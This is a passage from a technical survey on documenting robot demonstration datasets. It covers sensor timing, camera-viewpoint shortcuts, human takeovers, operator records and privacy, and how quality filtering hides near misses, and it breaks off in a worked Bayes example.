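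With the 55 ms delay that Yang and colleagues measured, the same frame would be out by 0.11 m. If the program stamped frames on arrival, the delay would be 88 ms and the error almost 0.18 m. Yang and colleagues can correct for this because they know the delay. The 315 ms delay in *FELT* would produce an error of 0.63 m at this speed, but subtracting the measured delay leaves only its variation from frame to frame. A short unmeasured delay can therefore leave a larger error in the record than a long delay that has been measured and subtracted.

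Resampling can hide such problems. Sensors run at different rates, so a script normally puts all the streams on one time grid before training. *FOMI* (2026), a device for teaching robots contact-heavy tasks, records images at 100 Hz, tracked poses at 120 Hz and encoder readings at 200 Hz. *Pixel* fills each slot in the grid with the latest sample available, so some samples are repeated and others are skipped. A lost frame then looks like a moment when nothing moved. *FOMI* flags any gap between images of more than 20 ms before resampling and excludes the affected episodes.

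Capture times can also improve the policy. *Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) compared a policy that received the capture time of each observation with an ordinary policy that assumed even spacing. In a simulated task of picking objects off a moving conveyor, the time-aware policy succeeded in 82.0% of attempts and the ordinary one in 73.1% when the timing was the same as in training. When the sensors' rates and delays varied moderately, success fell to 77.6% and 15.6%, respectively. Some of that gap comes from training on varied timing, which by itself raised the ordinary policy's average over five altered conditions from 6.3% to 26.9%. Capture times mattered less on slower tasks with stationary objects. A dataset of mugs on a table may therefore train a good policy despite poor timing records, but still be useless for working out how close a person came to the robot.

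### How a camera position becomes a false cue

Policies can depend heavily on where the camera stood during training. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, after moving the outside camera but leaving the tasks unchanged. The success rate of π0, a VLA, fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. OpenVLA-OFT, which also has a wrist camera, fell from 97.1% to 59.7%, and a version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. Some of the changes were small, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but others doubled its distance or swung it far around the scene. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, which is accurate only for the smaller ones.

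Some newer policies cope much better with a moved camera, but the standard LIBERO score doesn't show which ones. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models on the same test. OpenWAM-α scores 99.3% on standard LIBERO and 33.8% with the camera moved, while UniWAM scores 99.2% and 92.0%. An average over all kinds of change can also hide poor performance when the camera moves, because only 1,599 of the 10,030 test variants move it, by the count in *DIVA* (2026). For example, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall but 60.9% for camera changes.

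Varied training data helps a great deal. Fei and colleagues retrained one model on more than 20,000 varied trajectories, which raised its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained with one camera position scored 16.8% when the camera moved. Adding data from other positions raised this to 74.7%. Training on pairs of images showing the same moment from two positions, with a penalty when the predicted actions differed, raised it to 87.2%. These results all come from simulation, where the camera positions are already known, whereas in real recordings someone has to write them down.

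A worse problem arises when the camera position correlates with the task. Suppose the laboratory records "put the mug on the shelf" with the tripod on the left, and a week later records "put the bowl in the sink" with the tripod on the right. A policy can then fit the training data perfectly by identifying the task from the camera view alone, without using the instruction. This is called shortcut learning.

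Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two small datasets, each with its own camera position, object and instruction, then gave the instruction from one dataset while using the camera position from the other. The policy tended to do the task that matched the camera position. Its success rate was 0.2, and its shortcut score, a human rating of how far it followed the false cue, was 0.6. When they added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions, success rose to 0.75 and the shortcut score fell to 0, even though the original two tasks still had one camera position each.

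Their theory helps to explain why the third object worked. They measure how closely task and viewpoint go together with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it is

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $u$ is the task, $v$ is the viewpoint, and $C$ adds up the entropies of both within each dataset, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, $C = 0$ and the value is 1. With four equally common viewpoints per dataset, $C = 4$ and the value is 0.5. This is less of an improvement than it looks, because every viewpoint still belongs to only one dataset and still gives away the task. If instead half the episodes in each dataset show a shared third task, the value falls to 0.4 and the viewpoint no longer settles which task to do.

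In simulation, Xing and colleagues did find that a wider range of viewpoints within each dataset reduced the shortcut. But when they went from 2 viewpoints to 10 by giving every task its own, success on new combinations fell to zero for one of the models. A datasheet that lists ten camera positions would make the second dataset look more varied. The problem only becomes visible when the record links each episode's instruction to its camera position, so that a reader can count the combinations:

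| Instruction | Left tripod | Right tripod |
|---|---|---|
| Put the mug on the shelf | 50 episodes | 0 |
| Put the bowl in the sink | 0 | 50 episodes |

The zeros mean that a policy could use the camera as a cue. Testing whether it does requires asking for the mug with the camera on the right. Researchers can look for such patterns without records. Xing and colleagues compared the first image of each episode in 27 of the Open X-Embodiment datasets and found that the datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap. However, they could not identify which cues the policies trained on this collection had learned.

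Counting combinations also requires consistent camera names across datasets. To pretrain a small VLA, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, gathered 481 datasets that individual users had shared online, with about 22,900 episodes. A camera called "images.laptop" could have a top, side or wrist view. They found that this inconsistency hurt pretraining, so they assigned every camera to a standard view by hand, giving priority to top, wrist and side, and renamed the streams in that order. The new names indicate roughly what kind of view to expect, but they can't fill in the table above because "side" could be left or right. Liang and colleagues had to correct mislabelled camera names in data from large research collections too.

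### What the sensors missed

A gripper holding a mug looks much the same at 5 newtons as at 50. Unless something bends or breaks, excessive pressure can be detected only if the recording includes force or touch data, or the commands, measured positions and stiffness needed for a rough estimate. Even a force sensor can miss an impact if its sampling rate is too low. At 20 Hz, samples are 50 ms apart, so a 10 ms knock can fall between two of them.

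People can be missing in the same way. The tripod camera sees the table but not the floor behind it. If a colleague walks up behind the arm and stops 20 cm from its elbow, the files will contain an ordinary successful episode. Someone who later searches the dataset for people near the robot will find none, and there are several possible reasons:

| What happened | Example | What the record needs |
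|---|---|---|
| It did not occur | Nobody came near the arm | Evidence that a working sensor covered the area throughout |
| It was not sensed | Someone stood outside the camera's view | Mounting and field of view, so that a reader can mark the area as unobserved |
| It was sensed but dropped | A crop removed the edge of the image where someone stood | The original recording, or at least the processing steps and what they removed |

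The released files look identical in all three cases. Unless the record shows that a sensor covered the area, it is safest to treat the area as unknown.

Routine data processing can discard sensor information. The crop in the mug example removes a quarter of the image's width. Shukor and colleagues dropped camera views that their model didn't use, which was reasonable for training, but a dropped view might have been the only one that showed the doorway. *FOMI* excludes episodes in which tracking failed. If tracking fails more often when the tool moves fast or something blocks the view, those conditions will be underrepresented in the remaining data. Liang and colleagues filter out abrupt motions, which could be sensor faults or collisions. With a count of the episodes removed under each rule, readers would at least know where to look for gaps.

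### What later repair can recover

Camera extrinsics are the best candidate for repair because the robot can serve as the calibration target. Liang and colleagues track a point on the arm through the video. The joint readings and the kinematic model give that point's position in space, so software can solve for the camera pose that best fits the tracked pixels. It then adjusts the pose until a rendered outline of the arm matches the outline in the image. The same step estimates any constant time offset between the video and the joint readings. The method depends on a correct embodiment entry, since a wrong arm model gives a wrong outline.

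About 2,000 hours of the team's robot data, or 21%, arrived without extrinsics. Recovering them let the team express every action in the camera's frame. When the team left that 21% in the robots' own frames, success fell by only one to two percentage points on three simulated tests, for example from 64.4% to 63.4%. Missing extrinsics therefore seem to matter little for training, at least when most of the data has them. They matter more for measuring how far a hand was from the gripper.

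*Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) releases recovered camera parameters for 45,345 demonstrations. Two of its sources, BRIDGE and RoboMIND, did not include extrinsics, so the project assumed that each camera stayed fixed during a recording session. For RoboMIND, 49 poses cover 17,588 demonstrations. If a camera moved partway through a session, its recovered pose would be wrong for at least part of that session.

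Many episodes are hard to repair. *PointWorld* (2026) recalculated DROID's camera poses and could accurately label around 60% of episodes. When Xie and colleagues tried 20 DROID scenes, tracking failed in 5, and 14 of the other 15 gave accurate results. These methods need a clear view of the arm, so they probably fail most often in cluttered scenes. Sometimes the faulty data can only be deleted. For *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics*, people went through AgiBot World data and removed sequences in which the whole robot moved but the recorded camera pose stayed the same.

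Later processing cannot recover a force that nobody measured, a person outside every camera's view or a frame that the computer never saved. It can sometimes recover a delay. A constant camera delay shows up as a mismatch between the arm's movement in the video and its joint readings. A delay that changes from frame to frame is much harder to separate from noise, and for a touch sensor's delay, the video may contain nothing to compare the readings with.

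Recording a camera's serial number can help recover missing calibration values. *3DROID* (2026), which builds 3D scenes from DROID, found camera intrinsics that were all zeros and excluded four of its released scenes from the image-quality evaluation for that reason. For one further scene, it used the median intrinsics from 501 other episodes with the same camera serial number.

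## Recording who or what controlled the robot

The control source is who or what produced the action at a given moment. A record has to state it separately because the action numbers look the same whatever the source. An elbow target of 70.6 could come from an operator's hand, a script or a policy. The record needs to include the control source at every time step, just as it includes the action.

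| Control source | On the mug arm | What to record with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | The operator moves the leader arm and the follower copies it | The device, and any software that assists the operator |
| Hand guiding | A person holds the working arm and pushes it through the motion | Measured motion, since there may be no meaningful command |
| Scripted motion | A program plays back a fixed lift | Program version, and who or what started it |
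| Autonomous action | The policy chooses each command | Exact policy version |
| Shared control | The arm executes a blend of the operator's and the policy's commands | Both inputs, the blend and its weights |
| Human takeover | The operator replaces the policy for a while | Start, end, operator and reason |
| Human resetting | Someone puts the mug back on the table | When it happened and what they moved |

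One demonstration can involve several kinds of control. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a system in which the operator uses speech, a menu or a button to trigger short scripted motions partway through. If the record lists only "teleoperation", a reader will attribute the program's motions to the person.

Shared control is harder to label. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for two-handed robots with a copilot mode, in which the policy keeps controlling the robot while the person's movements add small corrections to its commands. The correction dataset stores the combined command that the robot executed. This works for imitation, but nobody can later separate the person's input from the policy's.

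Software that helps an operator steer can change the data even when a person is nominally in full control. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared policies trained on equal numbers of successful demonstrations recorded with and without such software. In 20 attempts, the policy trained on assisted data completed 19 grasps and 9 insertions, compared with 6 grasps and no insertions for the policy trained on unassisted data.

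Resets are easy to leave out of the record because the robot is usually idle during them, but they affect how hard the next attempt is. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) had a two-armed robot make two sandwiches in a row without a reset in between. Their starting policy completed 8 of 10 first sandwiches and 5 of 10 second ones. The sample is tiny, but the drop makes sense because any mess from the first sandwich carries over. If someone had tidied the station after every sandwich, the dataset would contain only the easier case.

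### A takeover in the middle of an episode

Suppose a policy tries to put the mug on the shelf. The episode lasts 60 seconds at 30 steps a second, and an operator takes over for 4 seconds:

| Seconds | Steps | Control source | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 930 | Policy, version 7 | Lifts the mug by its rim; the mug starts to tilt |
| 31–35 | 120 | Operator 3 | Levels the mug and grips it again |
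| 35–60 | 750 | Policy, version 7 | Sets the mug on the shelf |

If the whole episode is labelled only "success", the record doesn't show the takeover. A laboratory that counts such episodes will overstate how often the policy succeeds unaided, and imitation learning will use the grip on the rim as an example of good behaviour. Anyone searching the dataset for near misses won't find this one. Adding a single controller type for the episode doesn't solve the problem, because "policy" would be wrong for 120 steps and "human" for 1,680.

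Takeovers are common in this kind of data. Sa and colleagues logged 333 takeovers in 134 episodes. In *I3L* (2026), three operators supervised a robot hanging mugs, and after three rounds of correction only 40–55% of each operator's episodes were free of takeovers.

A flag that is on while the operator has control is useful, but it turns on when the operator reacts, which is after the mistake begins. Sa and colleagues therefore start the mistake label 1.5 seconds before the takeover. They exclude the 3.5 seconds before that when training their failure detector, because nobody knows whether the policy was already failing. For the mug, the label would start at 29.5 seconds, and the data from 26 to 29.5 seconds would be excluded. The 1.5 seconds is a guess applied to every operator and every mistake. If the record included an operator identifier, a laboratory could estimate each person's delay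 separately.

Other projects store more. *OopsieRecover* (2026) keeps a set number of steps before the takeover, the human-controlled steps, the steps after the policy resumes, and the type of correction. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) keeps the robot's action and the human's action side by side, with an indicator $m_t$ that is 1 while the person is correcting and 0 otherwise. The indicator matters because many policies predict a chunk of $T$ actions at once. A chunk starting at step $t$ counts as completely labelled by the teacher only if

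$$\prod_{j=0}^{T-1} m_{t+j} = 1$$

that is, if the person was correcting at every step of it. A takeover of $L$ steps contains $L - T + 1$ such chunks. With chunks of 50 steps, the 120-step mug takeover gives 71. A one-second takeover of 30 steps gives none, so a training program that accepts only complete chunks would ignore it.

The record should also name the method used to switch control from the policy to the operator, because the method can itself cause failures. On a robot hand with many joints, direct takeover makes the fingers jump to match the position of the operator's fingers, which can make the robot drop what it is holding. Li and colleagues instead transfer only the movements the operator makes after the switch, and report 87.5% fewer grasp failures than with direct takeover. If the mug falls just after second 31, the cause could therefore be the policy, the operator or the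 switching method.

### What to record about the operator

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Pseudonymous identifier | To group one person's episodes, and find them all if a habit turns out to cause trouble |
| Training and experience | Skill on this robot and task affects the policy, and total hours can mislead |
| Interface | The device limits which motions are easy |
| Delay | An operator who sees a late picture is reacting to a scene that has already changed |
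| What the operator could see | A person may rely on cues that the policy's cameras don't capture |
| Instructions | They explain regularities, such as everyone using the handle |
| Rules for aborting or retrying | They decide which attempts exist in the dataset |
| Shift length | Tired operators may move differently or react later |
| Pay and quotas | Pay per accepted episode could reward easy mug positions |
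| Anyone else with a stop button | A stop by a colleague can look like a policy pausing |

Pay, fatigue and stop buttons are on the list because they plausibly matter, rather than because anyone has measured their effect on a policy. There is some direct evidence that the interface matters. *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) collected 50 demonstrations of opening a drawer with each of two control methods. The policy trained on one set succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts and the policy trained on the other in none, though five attempts are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

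Retry rules can hide how often an operator fails. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a person takes over from a simulated robot shortly before or after a failure and tries to rescue the task. If the attempt fails, or if it succeeds but the operator doesn't like it, the operator tries again from the same point until one rescue is acceptable. All the accepted rescues succeed, but the operator succeeded in 88.8% of attempts. Without the rule and that figure, a reader would think these situations were always recoverable. One person did all the teleoperation and annotation, so it is also unclear how often someone else would have succeeded.

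### How much operators differ

The standard reference on this is a benchmark called robomimic, from Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six operators gave 50 demonstrations of each task, and the researchers sorted them into pairs by proficiency. One simulated task was to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The table gives success rates for plain behaviour cloning and for a version with memory of earlier observations:

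| Demonstrations from | Plain | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two least experienced operators (100) | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two most experienced operators (100) | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Both pairs together (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the weaker pair's data made the plain method worse and the method with memory better. Deleting the weaker operators' episodes would therefore have helped later users of the plain method but hurt those using the method with memory. With operator labels in the dataset, each user can decide whether to include those episodes. The results are averages of the best policy version from each of three training runs, so they all somewhat overstate performance.

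Successful demonstrations can differ just as much in their value for training, as Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) show in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*. Ten novices practised 90 demonstrations with a headset that displayed a target path, a grasp direction and a speed limit, while ten others practised the same number without guidance. Everyone then recorded 30 new demonstrations without guidance, and the researchers replayed each one on the real robot to confirm that it succeeded. They trained a separate policy on each person's data.

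For lifting a prism, the guided group's policies went from 14% success before practice to 75% after it, while the other group's went from 17% to 15%. On a cube that the guided group had never practised with guidance, its policies succeeded 91% of the time after practice, compared with 25% for the other group's. Two months later, without a refresher, both groups demonstrated picking up fruit, and the guided group's policies still did better, at 84.6% against 45.6%.

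The guided novices had mainly learned to be consistent. In simulation, Sun and colleagues wrote scripts that always completed the grasp. Policies trained on near-identical paths succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on varied paths. This gap probably overstates the value of consistency for large datasets, since each policy had only 30 demonstrations and the study used one learning method on one robot. The unguided group's result is more useful for record-keeping. These novices did not improve with ninety extra demonstrations, yet a field that counts hours or episodes would rate both groups as equally experienced, so the record should describe the training operators received.

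An operator's experience can also be specific to a robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a VLA from Physical Intelligence, describes a test in which ten of the company's most experienced operators tried to fold a shirt on a type of robot they had never used for that task. They averaged 375 hours of experience and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, about the same as the policy. An entry of "375 hours" would not show that they were new to the task on that robot.

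What the operator sees also matters. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices put a simulated mug in a box by teleoperation. Some saw the robot hand's real shape, and others saw only points at its fingertips and joints. Novices who saw the points with the thumb and index finger highlighted succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 320 of 600 for those who saw the real shape. Some of that gap could be chance, because each group had only six people and results varied widely from person to person.

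Demonstrations with the thumb and index finger highlighted were the worst novice data for a policy that worked from a 3D scan of the scene, at 46.3%, but the best for a policy that received the same hand points as input, at 57.3%. So there may be no single quality score that suits every later user. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) adds that even experts can struggle to tell which demonstrations are unreliable to copy, such as one that picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. Someone who knows about the operator and the display can reassess the data when the policy changes.

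### Work in the collection centres

Much of the newest data comes from paid staff in large centres, especially in China. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) visited one in Beijing for *具身智能数据“狂飙”，但还未完全实现模型验证* (September 2026). The centre belongs to the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and has more than 150 robots and copies of homes, shops and factories. Operators work for about 8 hours, mostly in a fixed area. A kitchen task such as picking up a cloth and wiping the stove might take less than a minute, and the operator repeats it many times.

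According to Xia Hualin, who runs the centre, operators also have to arrange props and tidy the scene, so a day yields about 6 hours of recordings. After three rounds of quality checks, 3 or 4 hours remain. Xia presents the rejections as a sign of high standards, which may be fair, but they also mean the checking rules heavily shape the dataset. A record should give the hours rejected under each rule, for each operator or team.

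Zhang Yufeng, chief executive of the robot company Unbounded Dynamics, told Yicai that operators in such centres move slowly because they lack the production pressure of a factory or shop. This is his impression, and his company uses little data of this kind. If he is right, a policy trained on the data could learn the same slow pace. The article gives no figures for pay or quotas, so it is hard to say how incentives affect the work.

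Slow or clumsy data can still be useful when it has suitable labels. Ai and colleagues label each episode with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and mark the segments that contain mistakes. When they run the robot, they set these labels to top quality, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of episodes reached. They tested the labels by training on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and then all of their laundry-folding data. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but could fall when they left the labels out.

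### Training on takeovers

Ordinary demonstrations rarely show the situations that a policy gets into through its own mistakes. To address this, dataset aggregation (DAgger) runs the policy, asks an expert for the right actions in the situations it reaches, and adds those answers to the training data. In the human-gated version, a person watches and decides when to take over. The simplest way to use the resulting data is to give takeover steps more weight. For one of their policies, Sa and colleagues weighted each takeover step nine times as much as an ordinary one.

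They also tried giving less weight to the autonomous steps that a learned model classified as failing. Completed sandwiches rose from 14 to 17 out of 20, which they say is within noise. Their failure detector improved more clearly when they added takeover labels to the hand-marked mistakes in its training data. It flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%, at the same false-alarm rate. But the test counted takeovers as the mistakes, so it measures how well the detector predicts operator takeovers, and operators may miss some failures.

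Physical Intelligence uses takeovers on a larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a VLA that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. People label every attempt as a success or failure. A second model, the value function $V$, then learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success. For each action, the advantage compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function expected:

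$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where the reward $r$ is −1 for each ordinary step. Suppose the value function expects 900 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 850. The advantage is −50 − 850 + 900 = 0, so the robot is on schedule. If the mug slips and the estimate rises to 1,000, the advantage is −150. Actions above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive" during training and the others "Advantage: negative". At work, the policy receives the positive label and so produces the kind of action that went with it.

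Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive. They keep the autonomous parts of the same episode in the dataset and use the value function to label them. They can treat the two differently only because the record shows which steps came from a person.

At second 30 of the mug episode, the mug is tilting and success is 900 steps away. The value function's training target there is the same as it would be if the policy had finished the episode alone. If operators rescue most tilting mugs, the value function could learn to underestimate the risk of failure when the policy acts without help. This is an inference from the method, and Amin and colleagues do not report it. Anyone with the takeover flags could test it by treating each takeover as the end of the policy's attempt.

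It is hard to say how much the takeovers contributed. In cardboard box assembly, each training round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers, and two rounds doubled the number of boxes assembled per hour. In folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without takeovers raised output by 50%. In another laundry test, also without takeovers, the policy reached a 97% success rate.

Labelling every correction as good relies on a convenient assumption, and Amin and colleagues themselves say that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while, rather than at a single bad action. Their corrections were worse than full demonstrations when scored using a strong reference policy, and often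 followed a different approach from the one the robot eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the other side.

In response, Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a hint. During training, the robot gets a bonus for corrective actions, and the bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer. A separate value estimate without the bonus keeps the robot from learning to cause takeovers. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, also assumes that corrections vary in quality. The expert operators at Physical Intelligence may well give better corrections than these eight people did, so the results don't contradict each other. The results suggest that a takeover record should include the operator's identifier and experience, the policy version, the outcome, and the takeover's exact start and end times.

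Evaluating a policy also requires the operator identifier. The three operators in *I3L* started with intervention shares of 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4%. Without the identifier, someone comparing two policies by how often people took over could conclude that one policy was worse when its operator was only more cautious.

### Operator identity and privacy

If operator 3 always grips the mug by the rim, an operator identifier lets an engineer find every affected episode and the policies trained on them. But combined with timestamps, takeovers and rejected episodes, the same identifier gives an employer a minute-by-minute measure of one person's work. Operators who expect managers to rank them this way may avoid difficult attempts or hesitate before taking over, which would also make the data worse.

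Many operator fields need not identify a person. The interface, instructions, retry rules, shift length and pay scheme are usually the same for a whole team, so a laboratory can record them once per site or session and publish them. The remaining, sensitive fields are the operator's identifier, experience and exact working times.

A pseudonym such as "operator 3" hides a person's identity from strangers better than from colleagues, because anyone with the staff rota can match the recording times to a name. Changing the pseudonym for each dataset makes this harder, but it removes the link between one person's episodes in different datasets, which an engineer might need to trace a fault.

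Grouping operators hides more about each person. The proficiency groups in robomimic are enough to repeat the comparison in the table above without knowing which operator was which, but not to trace one person's grip. Averages for small groups can still reveal individual results. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that four experts succeeded in 90.0% of trials on average, and that the average is 87.7% without the first author. Each expert did 100 trials, so the first author must have succeeded in 97. That is harmless in a paper about the author's own study, but the same subtraction would reveal one employee's result in a team of four.

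Restricted access is probably best for the sensitive part of the records. The public dataset would include the control source at every step and the operator's broad experience group. The laboratory would keep the pseudonyms, and someone outside the operators' line of management would hold the key linking them to names. An accident investigator could ask for the pseudonyms or the key. Outside users would have to trust the laboratory's account of who did what. Operators should know before they start who can see the records and whether managers may use them to set pay.

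Bystanders in homes have less say than employees over being recorded. Ai and colleagues trained partly on recordings from real homes, and Amin and colleagues' robot folded laundry in a new home for more than two hours. In that time, cameras can record children, visitors, letters and medicine bottles, and changing an identifier doesn't protect someone whose face is in the video. Deleting every frame that shows a person would protect them well, but it would also remove the evidence of how the robot behaves near people. Replacing each person with a plain silhouette and storing their distance from the arm keeps most of that evidence. The laboratory could restrict access to the original video and set a date for deleting it, but after that date nobody could check whether the silhouettes and distances were right.

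## Why datasets of successful demonstrations leave out hazards, near misses and recovery

A laboratory can record its arm, cameras and takeovers correctly and still release a dataset with almost no dangerous events. It excludes them through ordinary decisions about which attempts to make, which to save and which parts to cut. Most of these decisions are sensible for training, but they make the dataset a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

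### Hazard, failure, near miss and recovery

A hazard is a potential source of harm. This definition comes from an ISO/IEC guide for writers of safety standards and is repeated in Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. Standards differ on what counts as harm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard on assessing machine risks, leaves out damage to property. For robot data, it makes sense to count damage to property and to the robot itself, because a cracked mug may be the only sign that the gripper pressed too hard.

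A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. ISO 45001, a workplace safety standard, treats it as an incident without injury or ill health. *Incident*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the standard's note that an incident can occur even when everything conformed to requirements. A robot arm may therefore have a near miss while doing exactly what it was programmed to do.

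A failure is an attempt that does not meet the task's success criterion. A recovery consists of the actions that bring the robot from a disturbed or failed state back to a safe state or to the task. These four things can occur in almost any combination:

| What happens | Task outcome | Hazard | Near miss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm shelves the mug correctly but passes 2 cm from someone's hand | Success | Moving arm | Yes | No |
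| The gripper closes beside an empty plastic mug, with nobody in reach | Failure | None | No | No |
| The same miss, but the arm backs off and grasps the mug on the second try | Success | None | No | Yes |
| A mug of hot coffee tilts over someone's arm, and the operator levels it in time | Success | Hot liquid | Yes | Yes |
| The operator stops the arm just before it reaches a colleague's hand | Failure | Moving arm | Yes | Yes, to a safe state |
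| A glass mug falls and breaks | Failure | Falling glass | No, since harm occurred | No |
| A knife lies on the table and nobody goes near it | Success | Knife | No | No |

Four of the seven rows have the same success label. The knife is a hazard, which can be present for a whole episode, whereas the hand at 2 cm is a near miss, which happens at a particular time. Someone still has to decide what "could have caused harm" means, since an arm that moves slowly past a hand under a low force limit is less worrying than one that swings past at 1 m/s. Two laboratories with different thresholds would report different numbers of near misses from the same video, so each needs to publish its rule.

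### From the choice of task to the final trim

Selection starts before the robot is switched on, when teams choose tasks it can do and set up scenes in which it can do them. Liu and colleagues warn that a large dataset may overrepresent easy tasks and omit rare failures. Starting positions narrow the data too. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a collection of recoveries for the simulated LIBERO tasks, points out that the original demonstrations mostly begin from standard positions, while a recovery has to begin from a disrupted one.

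*RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 310,000 recordings from two-armed robots, collected in a standardised environment to reduce noise and bias from changing surroundings. Its tasks include 41 set in children's rooms, presumably recorded with no children present.

Operators try to avoid danger during an attempt. If a colleague reaches across the table, the operator slows down, waits or stops. This prevents some near misses, and others occur in attempts that nobody saves. The number lost this way is hard to estimate because unsaved attempts leave nothing to count.

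People frequently discard failed and near-failed attempts or label them only coarsely, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*. Researchers often then assume that the demonstrations they use are successful, as Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) do in general in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* The LIBERO benchmark they use supplies 50 successful human demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks. Filtering for success removes only the near misses that end in failure, so a demonstration in which a mug passes 2 cm from someone's hand stays in the dataset as an ordinary success if the task succeeds.

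### What the inspectors remove

Quality control then removes irregular episodes, including successful ones. In the procedure Hou and colleagues describe, software sorts the recordings into a report at the end of each day. Staff check a random sample and report any problems to the collection team. Inspectors then go through the remaining videos, first quickly for frozen or missing frames, then frame by frame or in slow motion for twelve kinds of fault. They log the time and a short description of each fault, and mark the episode for discarding, correction or re-collection.

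The table lists the twelve categories. The right-hand column is a guess at what a safety assessor might have learned from the same episode, and isn't part of the protocol.

| Category | What inspectors look for | Possible safety meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended contact | The gripper touches a cabinet, container or other non-target object | Collision |
| Pre-grasp collision | The gripper bumps the target or a neighbouring item before the grasp | Collision |
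| Target displacement | The robot pushes something that should have stayed put | Collision |
| Failed placement | The object falls, tilts or lands in the wrong place | Dropped object |
| Re-grasping | The gripper needs two or more tries | Recovery |
| Trajectory abnormality | Loops, detours or exaggerated corrections | Avoidance or recovery |
| Unsmooth motion | Hesitation, repeated small adjustments, abrupt transitions | An operator reacting to something |
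| Excessive speed | Motion far faster than normal teleoperation | Harder impacts |
| Robot arm abnormality | Shaking or oscillation | Mechanical or control fault |
| Non-standard operation | The recording ends before the arm returns home, or the final pause is too short or too long | Possible emergency stop |
| Data anomalies | Dropped or frozen frames, or objects passing through each other in simulation | Missing evidence |
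| Visual artifacts | Flicker, colour shifts or a frozen camera view | Missing evidence |

Each criterion is reasonable for an imitation dataset, but at least ten of the twelve could also point to something an accident investigator would want to see. If an operator hits the stop button because a colleague reached in, the recording ends before the arm returns to its home position, so the episode counts as non-standard operation. If the team re-collects it, a clean episode replaces it and the task looks complete. The daily feedback probably also teaches operators to avoid the listed faults, which is good for training but further reduces the number of recorded examples of those faults.

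None of the twelve categories concerns the distance between the robot and a person. A demonstration is flagged if the gripper touches a cabinet, but it can be released unflagged if the gripper passes 2 cm from someone's hand. The released data may therefore contain near misses with people, with no label to identify them.

Publishing counts from the inspection log would make up for much of this, because readers would know how often collisions, drops and early stops happened even after the videos were gone. Hou and colleagues clearly see some value in such episodes, since they trained one of their models on both failed and successful attempts.

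Trimming can remove a near miss from an episode that is otherwise kept. Lin and colleagues removed nearly motionless frames, which could include moments when the operator waited for a hand to move away. The cleaning program in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* marks frames with sudden jumps, extreme values, disagreement between states and actions, or gripper poses that don't match the joint angles. Frames in which an arm hits the edge of a table could easily be marked, because the command keeps advancing while the joints stop. The program marks only 1.3% of the hours, but collisions might well take up even less. The marked frames do remain in the files, so readers can inspect them.

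A recording also doesn't show anything that happens after it ends. If a robot arm leaves a mug on the edge of a shelf and returns home, and the mug falls a minute after the recording stops, the episode stays in the dataset as a success.

### How far selection changes the rate

Suppose that the mug laboratory makes 10,000 attempts and 200 of them, or 2%, include a near miss. It keeps 95% of the ordinary attempts and 5% of the near misses. These figures are invented, but they show how large the effect can be. By Bayes' rule,

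$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{kept}) = \frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{event})\;P(\text{event})}{P(\text{kept})}$$

The laboratory keeps 0.95 × 9,800 = 9,310 ordinary attempts and 0.05 × 200 = 10 near misses, or 9,320 of the 10,000 in total. The share of near misses in the dataset is therefore

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{0.932} \approx 0.0011$$

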